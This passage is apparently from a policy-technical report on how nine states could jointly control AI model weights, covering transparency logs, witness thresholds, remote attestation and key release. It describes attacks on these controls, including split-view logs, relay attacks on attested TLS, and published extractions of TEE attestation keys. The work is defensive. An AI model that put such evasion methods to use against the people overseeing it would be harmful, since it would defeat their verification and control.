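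In the joint project, chip firmware is the easiest target because a manufacturer under pressure from its government could sign one version for the host's data centre and another for the other eight states to examine. The approval checker needs six signatures, but six members could sign a second version without telling the other three, or a thief could steal six keys and sign one.

A transparency log makes it difficult to keep a malicious file secret. The log is an append-only list of approved files, and the data centre's updater refuses any file that isn't on it. An attacker must either add the malicious file to a list that all nine states read or show the updater a different list.

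### Building the tree

The enforcement software might have only a few releases a year, and each state could easily keep a plain list of each release's hash. But the members may also want to log every approval and every release of the key, and a machine should be able to check one entry without downloading the rest. A Merkle tree allows this by condensing the whole list into a single hash.

Suppose a log has four entries, one for each release so far, and their hashes are 52, 19, 41 and 70. To combine two hashes in this toy version, write them side by side and keep the remainder after division by 97. Start with the two pairs:

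5219, which leaves 78.

4170, which leaves 96.

Then combine the results:

7896, which leaves 39.

The tree has the four releases at the bottom, 78 and 96 above them, and 39, the root, at the top. With a real hash function, nobody can change an entry without changing the root. The log's operator signs the root and the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies that logs put a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Otherwise, an attacker could pass off a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

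### Proving that an entry is there and that the log only grew

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the data centre receives the third release and knows the root is 39. The operator sends it two numbers, 70 and 78. The machine hashes the file it received, gets 41, and works its way up the tree:

4170, which leaves 96.

7896, which leaves 39.

The result matches the root. If the host had supplied a tampered file with the hash 36, the machine would have calculated:

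3670, which leaves 81.

7881, which leaves 24.

This doesn't match, so the updater rejects the file. An attacker could easily find numbers that fool the toy version, but not numbers that fool SHA-256.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A log with a million entries has about 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes, while the full list of hashes would take 32 megabytes. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof.

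A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing or removing old ones. Suppose the log gains two releases with the hashes 25 and 60:

2560, which leaves 38.

3938, which leaves 58.

The new root is 58. A state that kept the old root, 39, needs only the number 38 to repeat the last step and confirm that the new tree contains the old one. If the operator had secretly replaced 41 with 36, the root of the old half would be 24 and the new root would be 13. The state would still get 58 from 39 and 38, so it would detect the change when it compared its result with the new root.

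One hash is enough here because the old log forms exactly one branch of the new tree. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, a log that grows from three entries to seven needs a proof of four hashes. For a log of a million entries, the proof never needs more than 21 hashes.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can create a split view by keeping two trees, one with the tampered binary for the data centre and one without it for the member states. Both trees grow correctly, and all their proofs are valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can use a split view to get around the checks in their design, so users have to trust each log.

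Nine governments could catch a split view among themselves by comparing roots over the telephone. The machine in the data centre can't do that because the host controls its connection to the outside, so it needs a checkpoint signed by independent parties, known as witnesses.

A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log. To get a new one signed, the operator must supply a consistency proof between the two, and the witness signs only if the proof is valid. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting histories. The machine has the witnesses' public keys built in, so it can check their signatures without contacting anyone.

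Running a witness takes few resources because it stores only one checkpoint per log and doesn't read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post on a site for log developers, points out that a witness could not check whether the firmware in a log was legitimate. Each member state would therefore also run a monitor, a program that reads every new entry and compares it with the state's own rebuild.

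### How many signatures the machine should demand

Suppose each of the nine members runs a witness, and up to three members may collude with the operator. If the machine requires six signatures, the operator can show one tree to three honest witnesses and another to the remaining three. The colluding witnesses sign both, so each tree gets six signatures and the split view succeeds.

The machine can prevent this by demanding seven. In general, if there are n witnesses and the machine demands k signatures, two sets of signatures must have at least 2k − n witnesses in common. If this number is greater than the number of colluders, f, at least one honest witness would have to sign both trees, which it won't do. The condition is

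2k − n > f.

With nine witnesses and three colluders, 2k must be greater than 12, so k is seven.

The same three members could then stop every update by refusing to sign, since only six witnesses would remain, even though the project's approval rule requires four members to block an action. Nine witnesses can't solve both problems, because preventing a split view means requiring at least seven signatures, while letting updates continue despite three refusals means requiring at most six. Syta and colleagues give the general rule that a system needs 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f dishonest ones, so tolerating three requires ten.

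The members could therefore add a tenth witness, perhaps at a university or an international agency that all of them accept. The machine would still require seven signatures, which it could get even if three witnesses refused to sign. Niels Möller reached the same threshold in a message to the mailing list of Sigsum, a log project. His table gives a threshold of seven for both nine and ten witnesses, but with nine the system tolerates only two dishonest ones.

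Another arrangement sets different signature thresholds for machines and monitors. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a system in which users accept a checkpoint with three signatures out of ten, as long as monitors regularly collect eight. In the nine-member project, the machine could accept six signatures while each state's monitor requires seven. Three members could no longer block updates, but the others might discover a split view only after the machine had installed the bad file. They might also struggle to tell a split view from a refusal to sign.

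### Logs in use

The best-known transparency logs record website certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular site. A browser trusts dozens of certificate authorities directly, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In August 2011, attackers used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, the certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that had known of a break-in for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but DigiNotar's records were too incomplete for a final count.

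Certificate Transparency, which Google developed in response, puts certificates in public logs so that site owners can look for ones they didn't request. In September 2015, Google found from the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for Google's own site without permission. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates, and Google quickly found more by searching the logs. After further discoveries, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether in 2018.

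A log helps only if somebody reads it, and even experts can fail to. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the American company Cloudflare. Cloudflare offers certificate alerts to its customers, but they didn't work for numeric addresses. It learned of the problem from outsiders in September 2025.

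Certificate logs also have a weakness that a joint project can avoid. So that websites don't have to wait, a log can respond to a new certificate with a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, and browsers usually check only the promise. Syta and colleagues wrote in 2015 that an attacker who controlled the keys of one certificate authority and two logs could deceive chosen users with a certificate that no public log contained. The enforcement software changes so rarely that its updater can wait for proof that a new version is in the log before installing it.

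Honest operators can also damage a log by mistake. IPng Networks, which runs several certificate logs, had to retire one in September 2025 after a software bug put wrong data into two entries. An operator can't correct an entry, because the correction would look exactly like tampering. The members should therefore agree in advance on how to close a damaged log. They could have the witnesses sign a final checkpoint, so that nobody can add entries later, and then start a new log.

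The checksum database for the programming language Go is closer to what the joint project needs. When Google's servers first fetch a version of a Go package, they log its name, version and hash. The standard download tool then checks an inclusion proof for every package, so Google can't give one programmer a different file without leaving evidence. Package authors don't have to manage keys. Andrew Ayer, who has found faults in many certificate logs, runs Source Spotter, a service that checks whether the database gives everyone the same answers. Source Spotter also rebuilds Go's own compiler from source and compares the result with the published version, as Reproducible Builds reported.

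Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, records signatures in a public log called Rekor. The chip company NVIDIA wanted to search the log for signatures that someone else had made in NVIDIA's name, which would suggest a stolen identity. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the original log grew about 50 times faster than a monitor could search it. A redesigned version, released in October 2025, made searches roughly a hundred times faster. Sigstore promised in *Rekor v2 GA* to add witnesses soon, and listed them in an update the following month.

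The joint project's log would be much smaller, but the members should still decide what their monitors will search for before they choose the log's format. For example, if an entry doesn't identify the part of the software it concerns, a monitor can't determine which national rebuild to compare it with.

### Research on collective signing

Syta and colleagues built CoSi, a system that lets thousands of witnesses sign each statement. It passes requests through a tree of computers and merges the answers into one short signature, typically under 100 bytes. In their tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. A project with nine or ten witnesses doesn't need this technique, because a file can carry all their signatures. But the members could use it to add hundreds of universities, companies and other governments as witnesses, which would make it much harder for any one state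 to corrupt enough of them.

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2017) combines collective signing with reproducible builds. Some servers rebuild each release from source, witnesses check that it follows the agreed rules, and a log stores the signed result. Users accept a release only after these steps. On reproducible Debian packages, the automated process took about five minutes per release. In a test with data from the Python package index, users got security comparable to checking every update themselves, with a fifth of the bandwidth.

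*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a log for Debian-style updates. Monitors rebuild packages after release, so a slow build doesn't delay an update. This is sensible for a distribution with tens of thousands of packages, but the joint project has far fewer releases to check and more to lose from a bad one. Its members should normally finish rebuilding each release before the machine can install it.

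### Witness networks in 2026

Public witnesses exist, but most are not yet ready for work this serious. The Witness Network, an open project, keeps lists of logs that participating witnesses add automatically. Valsorda used the network to find three witnesses for a small public service and required signatures from two of them.

Google's log team runs witnesses for development and for staging, the trial stage before full service. It is still preparing one for production, according to Transparency.dev. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, both supported until the end of 2029, but gives no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users may well encounter bugs and that nobody receives an emergency call if the server fails.

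Google's team has also given 15 small, purpose-built devices called ArmoredWitnesses to custodians around the world. The devices' hardware and software designs are open, and anyone can reproduce the software. But one team is responsible for all the devices, so 15 signatures don't represent 15 independent organisations.

Möller noted that if a rule required eight of these 15 signatures, an attacker could get two different histories accepted by compromising only the log and one device. The log could show one history to seven honest witnesses and the other history to the remaining seven, and the compromised device would sign both, giving each history eight signatures. Möller still considered eight a reasonable starting point, because the easiest attack was probably through the devices' software updates, which could give an attacker control of all 15.

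The same problem would affect a joint project whose nine members all ran the same witness program. Each state should use its own program, or at least compile and update a shared one itself. The job is simple enough for a small team, and governments can afford staff to keep a witness running day and night. The states also have conflicting interests, so their nine witnesses might be harder to corrupt as a group than the public witnesses.

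### Noticing a bad release in time

A log makes a bad release visible but doesn't prevent it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that a log can't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, although it does stop an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build.

Detecting a false website certificate after it has been issued is often enough, because browsers can then reject it. But nobody can recall stolen model weights, and if a malicious approval checker ran for an hour before a monitor noticed it, the host might already have a copy of the key.

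To give members time to check a release, the updater could wait, perhaps for two weeks, after the release enters the log before installing it. Every state's monitor would compare the new entry with the hash from its own rebuild and alert the other states if the two differed. The updater would also need a way to receive an objection, since an alarm in Ottawa or Tokyo doesn't stop a machine in the host's building. It could require six members to sign the release again at the end of the wait. This wouldn't stop a conspiracy of six, but the other three would know about the release before it ran and could respond politically.

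The waiting period depends on the monitors working every time, so the members should include them in the drills that test their rebuilds.

### Machines that see an old log

The host can disconnect the data centre from the network or pass on only the messages it chooses. It can't forge the witnesses' signatures, but it can keep sending the machine an old checkpoint whose signatures are still valid. The machine might then keep running a version with a known flaw because it receives no notice that the members have replaced that version. As Valsorda explains, an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one.

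Witnesses can include the time in their signatures, and the machine can reject a checkpoint older than, say, a day. But the machine then needs a reliable clock, and the host may be able to set it back. Syta and colleagues describe how attackers can falsify the time to make a computer accept expired credentials.

To avoid relying on the clock, the machine could send the witnesses a new random number to sign together with the latest root. Their signatures would show that they had signed after the machine's request. If the machine didn't receive enough signatures within a set period of its own running time, it would stop releasing the key. With a one-hour limit, a damaged cable could shut down the whole project, while a one-week limit would let the host run an outdated version for up to a week. The hardware would also have to protect the timer, because the host might slow it down.

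### What to log when the software is secret

A log doesn't need to contain the software itself. The members could log only hashes, which reveal almost nothing about a file that outsiders can't guess. Sigsum takes this approach and logs signed hashes. An entry for the enforcement software could contain:

- the name of the part and its version number
- the hashes of the source code, the build recipe and the binary
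- the hashes of the statements that the states signed after their rebuilds

Logging hashes instead of the files themselves also prevents permanent leaks. Nobody can remove an entry from a log, so a secret file or password put there by mistake would stay for good.

A plain hash lets someone who obtains a stolen file confirm that it is genuine. It also lets an outsider discover a predictable item, such as a setting with only a thousand possible values, by trying them all. The members can prevent both by hashing each item together with a random number that only they know, as in the commitments for their rebuilds.

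Even then, an unscheduled entry suggests that the members have found a serious flaw, and outsiders may start looking for it before the data centre has installed the repair. The members could add meaningless entries at regular intervals to hide the timing of the real ones. They could also restrict the log to the nine states and their witnesses, but this would keep out independent researchers, who might notice things that governments miss.

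A hash is of little use to a member state that can't get the file. Valsorda's service stores each original before it logs the hash, because a lost original would look the same as a refusal to hand over a malicious one. The joint project should have a similar rule. All nine states would receive the complete file first, and their witnesses would sign a checkpoint only after every state had confirmed that its copy matched the new entry. A state that refused to confirm could hold up a release, so the members would need to settle such objections the way they settle build disputes.

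With closed firmware, the log stops the manufacturer from making a special version for the host without the other states getting a copy, though it doesn't show what the file does. If researchers find a back door years later, the signed entry will prove which file the company supplied and when.

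## Remote attestation: how a machine reports what it is running

Auditing the source code, rebuilding the binary and finding its hash in the log do not show a member state whether the machines in the host's data centre run that binary. The usual way to check this from a distance is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded.

### One report, from power-on

When a server starts, the first code to run comes from a chip's read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This code hashes the firmware before starting it. The firmware then hashes the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel hashes the approval checker. Engineers call this process measured boot and each hash a measurement.

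Each stage has to hash the next one before starting it. If the approval checker reported its own hash after starting, a malicious version could report the hash of the approved one. With measured boot, the kernel records the checker's real hash before starting it.

The hardware combines the measurements in a register, a small store that software can add to but not overwrite. Each new measurement changes the register's value by the rule

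new value = H(old value, measurement),

where H is a hash function. The toy rule from the log's tree, with remainders after division by 97, can stand in for H. The register starts at 0, and the four measurements are 52, 23, 19 and 41:

Firmware: 0052, which leaves 52.

Bootloader: 5223, which leaves 82.

Kernel: 8219, which leaves 71.

Approval checker: 7141, which leaves 60.

Now suppose the host installs a checker that accepts five approvals instead of six, and its hash is 36. The last step changes:

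Altered checker: 7136, which leaves 55.

The altered checker can add more measurements, but to hide itself it would have to find one that turns 55 into 60, which is impractical with a real hash function. Restarting the machine resets the register to 0, but the boot process then measures everything again.

The number 60 proves nothing by itself, because the host could send it from any computer. A state therefore begins by sending a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once. The hardware signs the nonce together with the register's value, using a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. When the signed report arrives, the state checks three things:

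- The signature is valid, and a chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip's manufacturer.
- The nonce is the one the state sent, so the host isn't replaying an old report.
- The register's value equals the reference value, which is the value the approved software should produce.

A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) points out that many trusted execution environments (TEEs) have no clock of their own. They would have to use an outside clock, which the host could change. The nonce shows that the hardware signed recently, but the measurements may be much older, since a server that started in March will still report March's measurements in June.

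### Who does what

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, gives a name to each party in an attestation, whatever the brand of chip. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as general guidance rather than a formal standard.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In the nine-member project |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report, called evidence | A machine in the host's data centre |
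| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its signing key | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Each state's own rebuild team |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements | A program that each state runs at home |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | Each state's key service, which holds its share of the key |

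In ordinary business use, a manufacturer often supplies both the endorsement and the reference values. The member states should divide these jobs. Only the manufacturer can say which signing keys it put into its chips, but any state that has rebuilt the software can calculate the reference values by hashing its own binaries and repeating the register calculation in the order the machine loads them. If Japan's rebuild of the checker has the hash 41, Japan knows without asking the host that a machine running the agreed software will report 60. For closed firmware, the state can only use the hash of the file that the manufacturer gave to every member.

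Calculating one register value for a whole fleet is difficult. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an article about the security chips in ordinary servers, explains that a single register can reflect the firmware version, patches to the processor's microcode and the startup settings, and that updating any of these produces a completely different value. If a register combined three versions of the firmware, two bootloaders and four kernels, it could have 24 legitimate values (3 × 2 × 4). Machines can therefore send a list of the individual measurements along with the register. The verifier repeats the calculation to confirm that the list produces the register's value, and then needs only nine reference values (3 + 2 + 4) to check the measurements. If the host falsifies the list, it won't match the register. The members could also avoid most of the problem by keeping every machine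 identical.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, a machine obtains a signed result from one verifier and shows it to everybody. In the background-check model, each relying party passes the evidence to a verifier of its choice. The passport model takes less work, but anyone who controlled the single verifier could make all nine states accept a false machine. The background-check model suits governments that distrust each other, since a corrupt verifier in one state would mislead only that state.

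### No report, no key

The Trusted Computing Group stresses that a verifier needs something to grant or withhold based on a machine's report. Attestation does nothing for security if the verifier files the reports and nobody reads them. In the joint project, each state can withhold its share of the key that decrypts the model weights. Birkholz and colleagues give a commercial example, in which a manufacturer releases the key to an AI model only after the customer's device has passed attestation.

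Suppose that six members have approved a request to run the model for one day on a certain machine. The release of the key could go as follows:

1. The machine starts, and its hardware measures the software. Inside the TEE, the software creates a new pair of keys for this request. The private key stays in protected memory.
2. Each of the nine key services sends the machine its own nonce.
3. The machine answers each service with a signed report that contains the nonce, the measurements and a hash of the new public key.
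4. Each state's verifier checks the report against that state's reference values.
5. If the report passes and the request has six valid approvals, the key service encrypts its share with the machine's public key and sends it.
6. The machine decrypts six shares, assembles the key, runs the job and erases the key.

If the host has installed the altered checker, the machine reports 55 and the eight other states refuse to release their shares. The host can tell its own key service to ignore the mismatch, but that yields only one share. Even with four accomplices, the host would be one share short. Recording the encrypted shares for later doesn't help, because the private key that decrypts them disappears when the machine restarts to load different software.

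This arrangement also moves part of the enforcement out of the host's territory. In step 5 every key service counts the approvals independently, so a flaw in the data centre's approval checker can't release the key on its own. The rest of the enforcement stays on the host's territory, in the software that handles the key after step 5. A state that later becomes suspicious can refuse the next request, but it can't take back a share it has already sent. Short jobs therefore limit the damage, but they require more frequent attestation.

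### Processors, graphics chips and how their reports fit together

Four kinds of hardware are likely to produce these reports, and they differ in what they measure.

| Hardware | What the report covers | What signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers | The measurements that firmware and other software send it, usually for the whole machine's startup | A key inside the TPM |
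| Intel TDX, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine | The virtual machine's initial contents, plus later measurements in extendable registers | A protected Intel program called the quoting enclave |
| AMD SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent | The virtual machine's initial contents | Firmware on a separate small processor inside the chip |
| Nvidia GPU in confidential mode | The GPU's firmware and security settings | A key unique to that GPU |

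A TPM doesn't measure anything itself, as Birkholz and colleagues note, so its report is reliable only if the component that sends it the hashes is reliable. It also doesn't protect the server's memory, so an administrator could read the assembled key out of memory while the TPM correctly reported the approved software. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt the virtual machine's memory and are meant to keep out the operating system that runs the rest of the server, so one of them would have to protect the key release.

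Intel's design has registers that the virtual machine can extend as it loads more programs. AMD's report covers only what was in memory at launch, so recording later stages requires an extra component, such as a TPM simulated in software. This difference hardly matters for the approval checker, which is small enough to be in memory at launch. On AMD chips, the signing key normally depends on a secret unique to the chip and on the version of its firmware, so a verifier can tell which firmware version signed the report.

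The approval checker runs on a processor, but the decrypted weights have to reach the GPUs. A GPU's report doesn't cover the AI program, because software on the processor sends that program to the GPU after startup. A state therefore needs reports from both the processor and the GPU, and some assurance that the two chips are working together. Otherwise the host could show a good report from one GPU and send the weights to another.

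RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device. Its example is a large router with many circuit boards, in which one main board collects the evidence from the others and passes it on. In an AI server, the protected virtual machine would play the part of the main board. It opens an encrypted connection to the GPU, checks the GPU's certificate and asks for a report. Then it asks the processor for its own report and fills in a field that the hardware signs without interpreting. The members could have it put the following hash there:

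report data = H(nonce, public key, GPU report).

The processor's signature now covers the GPU's report too, so the host can't swap in a different one. The signature proves that the measured software received that report, not that the report is true. The states have audited how this software chooses and checks its GPUs. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer AI chips support encrypted links that end inside the protected virtual machine, so the server's main operating system can't read the data on its way to the GPU.

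Verifying the GPU's report may involve its manufacturer. In November 2025, an IETF working group discussed a draft for machines that need several verifiers, with a processor plus a GPU as the first use case. When asked why vendors wouldn't release their checking policies, one speaker said vendors regarded the policies as intellectual property, and another mentioned costs. A company can accept a yes or no from the chip maker's own verifier, but for the member states this would mean letting an American firm decide whether American-designed chips had passed. They should therefore insist on getting the policy and the reference values before they buy the chips.

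False failures could also be expensive. If a training run needs 10,000 GPUs and each has a 0.1% chance of failing attestation because of a harmless fault, all of them will pass only about once in 22,000 attempts. The Trusted Computing Group warns that AI supercomputers have almost no slack and that one wrong signal can get hardware worth millions rejected. It wants nearly every failure to indicate a real problem. Until attestation meets that standard, the joint project would need spare GPUs and a rule for retrying. The rule should require a record of each failure so that the host can't repeat an attack until it works.

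### Systems that already work this way

Apple has tied attestation to a public log since 2024. When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone can send it to Apple's servers, which must decrypt the request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone first obtains the servers' attested measurements, then encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a software release in the log. If Apple's staff installed an unlisted version on a server, phones would stop sending it requests.

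Apple also removed the remote login, debugging mode and general-purpose logging that administrators normally rely on. The servers run only code that Apple has signed and that the attestation covers. On each restart, the hardware generates new random keys for the data volume, which makes anything left there unreadable.

Apple also inspects the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple does not issue the certificate that phones look for until this check is complete. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that reviewed the independence of Huawei's inspection centre, also examined Apple's statement about its controls over this process for the year to April 2026.

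A joint project could copy much of Apple's system, but not all of it. Apple publishes the binaries and only part of the source code, so researchers can inspect what the servers run but can't rebuild all of it. Apple may also publish a binary up to 90 days after logging it, while a member state needs the file before the machine runs it. Apple protects against a few compromised servers by hiding which user sent which request, so that an attacker can't direct a chosen person's data to one of those servers. That doesn't help nine states guarding one set of weights, because a single compromised machine that obtains the key is enough to expose the weights.

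In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which makes it a closer precedent for software that runs in somebody else's building. The servers combine Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Titan, Google's own security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists several safeguards that the member states would want too:

- For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.
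- An append-only ledger lists every Google server that belongs to the system.
- A separate protected virtual machine, cut off from outside input, holds the attested keys.
- Apple counts all the software on the server as part of the trusted computing base, including the firmware and the operating system outside the protected virtual machine.

In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google's account of the project, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say the two companies developed open-source software for the layer outside the virtual machine so that others can inspect it. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. However, the independent vendors are all American, so one government could still pressure them.

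Meta's Private Processing offers AI features for WhatsApp messages in a similar way. The messages go to TEEs on Meta's servers, and the phone is supposed to check the attestation before it sends anything. When Meta announced the system in 2025, it said phones would compare the measurements with a list kept by a third party. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Private Processing among the systems affected by a weakness in such connections that concerns the identity of the machine at the other end.

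### What a valid report leaves out

Attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded, but that software may behave differently later. If an attacker exploits a bug in the running approval checker, the binary's hash stays the same and the next report shows nothing wrong. A back door that the auditors missed would also go unreported. Requesting a new report every minute doesn't solve this, because an attack that changes only the program's working memory adds nothing to the register. Restarting the machine before each job removes such an attack but doesn't fix the bug.

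A report may also omit some of the firmware. A server contains network cards, disks and a management controller that lets staff restart it remotely, and each has its own small processor and code. A report from TDX or SEV-SNP deliberately leaves out most of this code because the TEE's encryption is supposed to make it harmless. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a malicious server operator can still learn things through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. Customers who worry about this also have to measure and audit the software that blocks side channels. Apple chose to do so in Google's data centres, and the member states have even more reason to, since their opponent owns the building.

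Settings and data can matter as much as code. If the approved checker read its list of member keys from a file that the host could edit, the host could control the checker. The list must therefore be part of the measured software, or the software must include the list's hash in the report data.

### Reports from the wrong machine

An attestation report normally identifies the software and the type of chip, but not the machine's location. Most attested connections use TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, in which a server ordinarily proves its identity with a certificate. Some attested versions replace this certificate with attestation evidence, which shows what software the server is running but not whose server it is.

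Sardar, Moustafa and Aura analysed two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026). They found that an attacker could divert a connection to any server in the world that ran the same software in a TEE. One compromised TEE could therefore endanger every connection that used these protocols. In the joint project, an attacker could divert Canada's key service from a machine that inspectors had sealed to an identical one in a laboratory where the host had defeated the chip's protection. Canada would still send its share, because the software would be correct and the signature genuine.

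In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe a related relay attack, in which a client accepts evidence from one machine while its encrypted connection leads to another. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The analysis assumes the attacker has obtained a temporary key from the attested software, but the attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine.

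*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) explains that the underlying problem is timing. These protocols produce the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on keys. The key that will encrypt the actual data doesn't exist yet, so the evidence can't refer to it. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, so he has an interest in defending the technology, but he is right that the finding concerns the connection protocol and not the chips' own protections.

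The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and several suppliers have acknowledged it. Sardar (2026) reported in March that there were no known attacks on attestation after the handshake, when the final key exists and the evidence can be tied to it. One of the suppliers, Privasys, switched to this method in September 2026. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's system and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems, vulnerable.

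The IETF has a working group on the problem, called SEAT. Under its charter, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the group is to write a standard that ties attestation both to the particular TLS connection and to the usual check of the server's identity, without changing TLS itself. Researchers are to analyse the protocol formally while the group writes it. The proposed standard that Sardar's team had criticised was withdrawn by its drafters in July 2026. By October the group had adopted only a document on security goals and use cases, and was still discussing rival drafts for the protocol. One of them keeps attestation inside the handshake and adds a further round of attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later round makes the earlier one pointless.

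The member states don't have to wait for the standard, because their key services could protect the shares without relying on TLS. In the six steps above, each service encrypts its share with a public key contained in the report. An attacker who relays a genuine report gets back a message that only the genuine machine can decrypt. Using a new key pair for each request also helps, since *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that some of these attacks have been made possible by stealing keys that a server reuses.

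Encrypting the share doesn't stop someone from diverting it to another real TEE that runs the approved software, because that machine would also pass attestation. The states also have to know which individual machines they mean to trust. Van Lare recommends a similar method, in which a machine receives a secret only after passing attestation, but wrongly claims that this makes diversion impossible because an impostor could not attest.

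*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that each machine prove which organisation it belongs to, on the assumption that a trustworthy organisation keeps physical attackers away from its servers. This works for a bank that rents computers from a reputable cloud company, but in the joint project the other members are guarding against the organisation that has the servers.

Of the approaches in RFC 9334, accepting only specific devices fits better. When the machines arrive, inspectors from several states could record the serial number and public signing key of every processor and GPU, seal the servers and enter the list in the transparency log. Each state's verifier would then reject any chip that wasn't on the list, even if its manufacturer vouched for it. Replacing a broken GPU would require another visit or a procedure the members had agreed on, which is a burden in a data centre where chips fail every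 week.

The members could check roughly where a listed machine is by timing its answers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that answers a trusted server within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. Producing a full attestation report can take longer than that, so the machine would answer using a key that an earlier report had confirmed. Timing would reveal that the host had moved a machine to a distant laboratory, but the members would need seals and cameras to detect a move to the next room. They also need the signing keys to stay inside the listed chips, and researchers have already extracted such keys from some processors.

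## How far states can trust the attestation hardware

An attestation report is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, and member states have two reasons to doubt the chip. The company that makes it holds the keys used to certify it and has to obey one government's laws. The chip is also on the host state's territory, where engineers can open the server.

### Who holds the root keys

When a member state checks a report from an AMD or Intel processor, it follows a chain of certificates back to a root key that belongs to the manufacturer. Anyone who controls one of these root keys can certify an ordinary computer with no protection, and a verifier that relies on the certificates alone will accept that computer's reports.

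The states can make it harder for a false computer to pass as genuine by accepting only chips that their inspectors have listed, because the false computer must then pose as one of those chips. But according to *TEE Anchor*, the manufacturer knows either the key that each chip signs with or the secret from which the chip derives it. The manufacturer could therefore sign a report in the name of a chip that the inspectors themselves had sealed.

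Nobody has shown that Intel or AMD has done this. But a government could order a company to do it and keep quiet, or a foreign intelligence service could steal the secrets. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says rival states are unlikely to trust chip makers to resist foreign governments, let alone the chip makers' own. The problem also affects ordinary cloud computing. Confidential computing, the industry's name for computing inside TEEs, is central to Europe's plans for a "sovereign cloud", as SC Media notes, but its main processors come from American companies.

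A second report from a chip whose maker answers to a different government would make cheating harder. Arm, a British company, has designed CCA, an equivalent of Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. When Ao Sakurai published *TEE Anchor* in September 2026, no processors with CCA were available, so its tests used an emulator.

### Four attacks in twelve months

Researchers published four serious attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs between September 2025 and September 2026.

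**Battering RAM (September 2025).** Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros that extracts data from protected memory. The attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard and leaves no trace. On AMD servers, the device can also defeat the measurements behind attestation, according to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD had known about the attack since February 2025 and considered it out of scope, meaning they don't claim that their products prevent it.

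In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign any report, and they passed off an Nvidia GPU's report from a different computer as their own. AMD's processors were also vulnerable. AMD said it planned no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel repeated that such attacks were out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025).

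**AMD Milan (May 2026).** In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the server's software and firmware, but no special equipment. The secret let them forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action because the attack depended on a flaw the company had already disclosed.

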